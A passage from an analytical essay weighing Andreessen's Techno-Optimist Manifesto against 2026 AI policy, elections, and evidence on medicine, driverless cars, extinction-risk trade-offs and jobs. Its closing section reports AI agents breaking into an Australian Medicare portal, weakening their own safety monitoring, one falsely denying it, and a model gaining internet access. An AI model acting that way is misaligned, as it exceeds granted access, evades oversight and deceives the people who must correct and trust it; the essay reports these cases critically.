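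The firm's next request was harder to meet. It wanted a federal law that would punish harmful uses of AI, leave the development of models alone and stop states from regulating that development. Lawyers call this last part preemption, because the federal rule overrides state ones. a16z argued that a start-up with a handful of employees cannot comply with fifty sets of rules. This is a reasonable point about cost, but it doesn't settle what the national rule should require, and Congress had not written one.

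In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans as well as Democrats wanted to keep state laws that protected children and performers.

The AI Action Plan followed three weeks later and gave the firm much of the rest of what it wanted. The administration endorsed open models, promised start-ups easier access to computing power, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding. It also asked government scientists to test leading models for dangers to national security, although the manifesto lists "risk management" among its enemies.

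Congress declined to include preemption in the annual defence bill that autumn, so Trump acted alone. In a December 2025 order, he set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened states with such laws with the loss of some broadband funding. The order fell short of the law a16z had wanted, because a president cannot repeal a state's statute. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

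Officials have sometimes used the manifesto's vocabulary. Vice President JD Vance told an a16z conference in March 2025 that he belonged to both the "techno-optimists" and the populists. But the orders and the action plan do not cite the manifesto, and their main themes, competition with China and dislike of red tape, were Republican themes long before Andreessen published it. Sacks was in the White House and the largest AI companies were also lobbying against state rules, so Trump would probably have followed much the same course without the manifesto.

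### "Shutting down AI"

In 2026 the Trump administration began to do things the manifesto condemns. Officials had grown worried about AI's ability to break into computer systems, especially after Anthropic's Mythos model. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* noted that the arrangement closely resembled the one under Biden. The job of reviewing the models went to a Commerce Department centre that was called the AI Safety Institute until the administration renamed it.

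On 21 May, Trump was due to sign an order extending such reviews. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, write that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, telephoned the president that morning to warn that voluntary reviews could harden into licensing. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump, and quoted a source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". Semafor reported that the callers succeeded by appealing to an "accelerationist crowd" inside the White House, including staff in Vance's office, and that OpenAI had supported the order. Neither outlet named Andreessen among the callers.

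The victory lasted twelve days, until Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The leaked draft had allowed 90 days. Both versions ruled out a mandatory licence for new models.

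Ten days after that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government issued an export-control directive barring every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of the company's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying. The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

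This was the main event behind Techdirt's charge, on 29 June, that Trump was "shutting down AI". Masnick added that the government had made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, and that officials were furious with Meta for refusing to let them vet its models. The headline is an exaggeration, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout and the Commerce Department had lifted the controls by 1 July. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department never explained the controls, and that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The controls may therefore have been partly the result of a quarrel with one company.

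Masnick's underlying comparison is sound, however. Biden's order had required some developers to report their safety tests, and a16z's founders treated that as a reason to change presidents. Trump's officials took two models off the market until they were satisfied, and did not publish their reasons. They were applying the Precautionary Principle, though its defenders usually ask for more explanation. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) quotes the sociologist Alondra Nelson's description of the administration's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement".

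Masnick also wrote that there had been "crickets" from Andreessen and Horowitz. That was not quite fair to Andreessen, who mocked AI regulation at about the time of the directive in a post reported by Coinlive. He joked that such regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages, and he sarcastically praised the large compliance industry they would create. But he was mocking safety regulation in general, and the post fell well short of his earlier campaign against Biden's much milder rules.

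### Leading the Future

By then a16z was also spending on elections. In August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a network called Leading the Future with $100 million (Fortune, 2025). Its main body is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

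The network has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026), and Brockman and his wife are also among the largest donors. By April 2026, the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's campaign money tracker, shows $75.1 million for the committees that disclose their donors.

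Longterm Wiki's *AI super PAC aligned with Techno-Optimist Manifesto* describes the super PAC as grounded in the manifesto. The founders and donors overlap, but the network's stated aims, to protect innovation and keep ahead of China, could have come from almost any technology lobby. White instead traces its design to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which shares a strategist with it and seemed to have frightened Congress in 2024. The alliance with Brockman is also hard to reconcile with the Little Tech Agenda's warnings about powerful companies shaping the rules for their own benefit. As a16z says, a single rulebook would help start-ups, but it would also help OpenAI.

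The rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, began a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic announced $20 million in February 2026 for a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections.

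### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future's chief target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a law on safety plans and incident reports for the largest AI models. He ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from federal records, put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries.

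Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did little for a16z's policy goals. A critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found it remarkable that Leading the Future did not celebrate the defeat. Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah state senate after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and attacking the super PACs' money.

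The network's advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) described one that cost about $372,000 to air. The ad called the congressional candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won the nomination. Such a victory gains the network an ally in Congress, but we can infer almost nothing from it about whether voters share the network's view of AI.

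In July Leading the Future was holding $31 million for the general election, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent only about $10 million on that election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

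AI super PACs of both camps spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Crypto groups spent about $170 million, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White found that both industries' PACs won the races their candidates were expected to win, but most of their money in competitive races backed losers. Fairshake came closest to claiming victory, telling a crypto newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. A PAC can raise its success rate by adding safe seats, and by White's count Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite. It won 10 of the 18 competitive races, and about half of its $154.5 million went to losers.

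Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Bores, the candidate it had spent the most on, had also lost, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. These losses suggest that AI money could not rescue a candidate, but they do not prove that it repelled voters, because it was a bad year for Republicans generally. In October Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

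### Preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not overridden the states' AI laws. The most detailed attempt is a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would freeze state laws for three years and, in return, subject the largest laboratories to audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The same article reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would give a16z a freeze of only three years, compared with ten in the 2025 moratorium, along with federal oversight of how companies develop models.

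Both sides of the regulation debate can quote Trump. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible if by "guardrails" he means voluntary reviews like those in the June order, but the directive against Anthropic was not voluntary.

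The new Congress may matter more than either remark. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, but thinks the Democrats' gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. The firm has sought a national standard since 2025, but people it spent money to defeat would help write this one.

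## How the manifesto's claims about AI compare with the record in 2026

Three years on, there is enough evidence to test some of what Andreessen wrote about AI. Several of his claims are forecasts about a technology that is still changing quickly, so a "guarantee" is easier to refute with evidence than to confirm.

### "A universal problem solver"

Andreessen writes that AI is "best thought of as a universal problem solver" and that it can save lives "if we let it". AI could be very good at solving problems without having saved anyone, so the two claims need different evidence. Solving hard problems in unrelated fields would support the first claim, while the second needs a comparison showing that fewer people die where AI is used than where it isn't.

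AI has achieved more in mathematics than almost anyone expected in 2023. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. A computer checked the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

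In October, OpenAI also posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had worked on about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). Solving or making progress on nearly one in ten is remarkable, but it falls well short of "universal", and none of these results has saved a life yet. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and a wrong answer hurts nobody.

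In medicine, AI can be good at solving a problem and still do little to help the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In one randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better model alone would not fix the problem, which was how the doctors used it.

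AI has done better at reading scans. A Swedish trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI, while in the other group software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

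The gain in detection is real, but the percentages slightly overstate it. They give the share of all cancers, whether found at screening or in the period afterwards, that screening caught. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 1.4 more than screening without it. Cancers that surfaced later fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers were presumably caught early, but others may never have made the woman ill. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it is not known how many lives the software saved.

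The evidence is stronger for car crashes, one of Andreessen's own examples. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, or about 55 fewer, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

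An independent study supports the direction of that result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It excludes minor scrapes that a human driver would not report to the police. Waymo's cars still had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The overall rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and there was none in Austin, where the sample was small.

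Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and its human benchmark excludes motorways. Waymo has also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused roughly three deaths over Waymo's mileage. The company has probably prevented dozens of serious crashes and at most a few deaths. Nearly 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and wider use of driverless cars could save many more lives.

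We know even this much partly because, since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars. The order doesn't require them to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

### "A form of murder"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting deaths "a form of murder". Murder normally means killing on purpose, and a regulator who holds back a medicine for testing does not intend anyone to die. Anyone who still calls such deaths murder would have to say the same of deaths caused by a company that releases a dangerous system early. It is more useful to compare how many deaths result from delay and how many from early release.

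Let D be the number of deaths that a delay causes, N the number of lives a catastrophe would take, and Δp the amount by which the delay cuts the probability of that catastrophe. The delay saves lives on balance if

Δp × N > D.

If delaying AI by a year led to one million deaths that it would have prevented, and eight billion lives were at stake, the delay would break even if it cut the risk of losing them all by one million divided by eight billion, or 0.0125 percentage points. If AI were about to abolish death, a year's delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, roughly the number that occur each year, and the delay would have to cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points to break even. The benefits measured so far are far below a million lives a year, but a delay would also postpone later, larger benefits.

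Andreessen can therefore be right that slowing AI would lead to deaths and still be wrong that it would lose more lives than it saved. His conclusion follows if the risk is close to zero, as he believes. If the total risk is 0.5%, even eliminating it would save fewer lives than a year's delay would lose at the 60-million figure. If the total risk is 5%, the low end of the average that Buterin took from a survey of researchers, a year's delay would have to remove 15% of that risk to save as many lives as it lost. Nobody can measure these probabilities, and well-informed people's estimates range from almost zero to near certainty.

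A delay might also fail to reduce the risk. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ended. A pause that came too early could discredit a later, necessary one.

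Bostrom's paper is a much more careful argument for haste than the manifesto, and it comes from a philosopher who helped to make existential risk a subject of study. He counts years of life for people who are already alive. On average they have about 40 left. If superintelligence went well, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now is then better than never launching if

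(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the risk that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any risk below about 97%.

That number compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a delay want to launch later. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he finds that immediate launch is usually best if the initial risk is low. Otherwise the best delay is typically a few years, and it is much longer only when the risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. He would pause near the end, when researchers have a system to test, a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Andreessen's objection to "any deceleration" applies to that pause too.

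One of Bostrom's simplifications overstates the harm of waiting. To match an average of 40 years left, his basic model gives everybody a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Across eight billion people, that comes to 200 million deaths a year. The true figure is less than a third of that, because many people are young and will not die for decades. With realistic death rates, the first few years of delay would do less harm.

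In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's framework leaves out future generations, whose inclusion would raise N and make delay easier to justify. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a substantial chance of dying in 2030 in return for a chance of living to 1,000, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions asking them. Bostrom does say that he is leaving future generations for later work and that his calculations do not by themselves support any policy.

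Regulators have options between full speed and a halt. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology's dangers both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use cannot be undone, and the company does not bear all the harm it might cause. They prove that the regulator's safest policy is to cap how fast the company may expand and raise the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator does not need to know everything the company knows, which partly answers Andreessen's Hayekian objection to central planners. But it does need to share the public's interests, and Andreessen would dispute that it does.

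California regulated driverless cars in roughly this way, with permits that companies earned in stages. Eight days after the manifesto appeared, the state suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise because a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand.

Another option is to spend more on safety without slowing AI development. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs faster growth in consumption against the risk of extinction and concludes that, even under conservative assumptions, society spends far too little on AI safety research. Its model cannot determine how fast AI should develop.

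### Jobs and wages

Andreessen argues that in a properly free market, comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". He adds that technology "drives wages up, not down". A lasting fall in pay or employment among people whose work AI can do would count against these claims, unless a recession or some other cause explained it.

Suppose an AI system can produce 10 designs or 20 letters in an hour, and a person can produce one design or 10 letters. The AI is better at both, but it gives up half a design for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a design. Ricardo's principle correctly implies that more gets done if the person writes letters and the AI produces designs.

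The wage depends on the price of AI. If an hour of AI costs $1, its letters cost five cents each, so nobody will pay the person more than $0.50 for an hour in which they write ten. If an hour of AI costs $100, its letters cost $5 each and the person can earn up to $50 an hour. The person should write letters in both cases. Comparative advantage shows that trade is beneficial, but not that the wage is enough to live on. Horses were still relatively good at some jobs after the tractor arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them.

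Andreessen can reasonably reply that prices fall too. If the AI costs $1 an hour, each design costs ten cents, and a wage of $0.50 buys five. If the AI costs $100 an hour, each design costs $10, and a wage of $50 still buys five. Either way, the person does better than by making one design an hour alone. But the lower wage buys less of anything that cheap AI does not make cheaper, such as land. Andreessen wants intelligence to be "too cheap to meter" and wages to rise without limit. For work that AI can also do, he can have both only if nearly everything else becomes cheap as well.

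In economists' models, wages also depend on whether there is still work that only people can do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh suppose that computers take over tasks in order of difficulty. Wages can keep rising if there are always harder tasks that only people can do and investment keeps pace with automation. If computers eventually master every task, wages collapse. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) finds that once AI can do all valuable work, a person's wage settles at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, as in the letters example. Workers' share of national income then shrinks towards zero.

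Noah Smith makes the best case for Andreessen's side in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He argues that there will never be enough computing power for all its possible uses, so it will be too valuable to use on work that people can do. He concedes that the argument could fail if AI competed with people for energy.

Andreessen says that 300 years of history prove him right about wages. Pay did rise enormously over the whole period, which supports him. But the economic historian Robert Allen has estimated that between 1780 and 1840, long enough to cover a whole career, British output per worker grew by 46% and real wages by only 12%.

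The evidence on how AI affects jobs and pay is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed little. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Both studies predate the much stronger systems of 2026.

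Call centres are a good test because chatbots can already do much of the work. News reports in May 2026 supported Andreessen. Philippine employment in the industry had nearly doubled since 2016, to two million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to Fortune (2026) that AI was making labour easier to trade between countries by removing language barriers. However, much of the growth since 2016 came before modern chatbots, and some of it was work that had moved from richer countries.

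By October the worldwide figures looked worse. The employment data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that the number of jobs was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline started in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove a link. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs. They found other work, as comparative advantage predicts, but usually for less pay.

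### "All the machines work for us"

Andreessen also writes that "All the machines work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. Machines that got around their owners' instructions would be evidence against this, and much stronger evidence if the owners could not stop them.

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). In June, one agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

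On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. An agent with no aims of its own can still switch off its monitoring if that seems to be part of finishing the job, so Andreessen's earlier assurance that AI has no such aims is less reassuring than he supposed.

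The harm appears to have been limited so far, and people were able to step in. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (August 2026). It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that this training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and the three-month silence over Medicare is a reason to treat 19 as a minimum.

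The eleven-day pause in September was also a deceleration of AI. If OpenAI's next model had been about to end all death, which nobody claimed, about 1.9 million people would have died during the delay, at Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Reducing the risk of extinction by 0.023 percentage points would have offset those deaths. Bostrom considers a pause by a single leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up.
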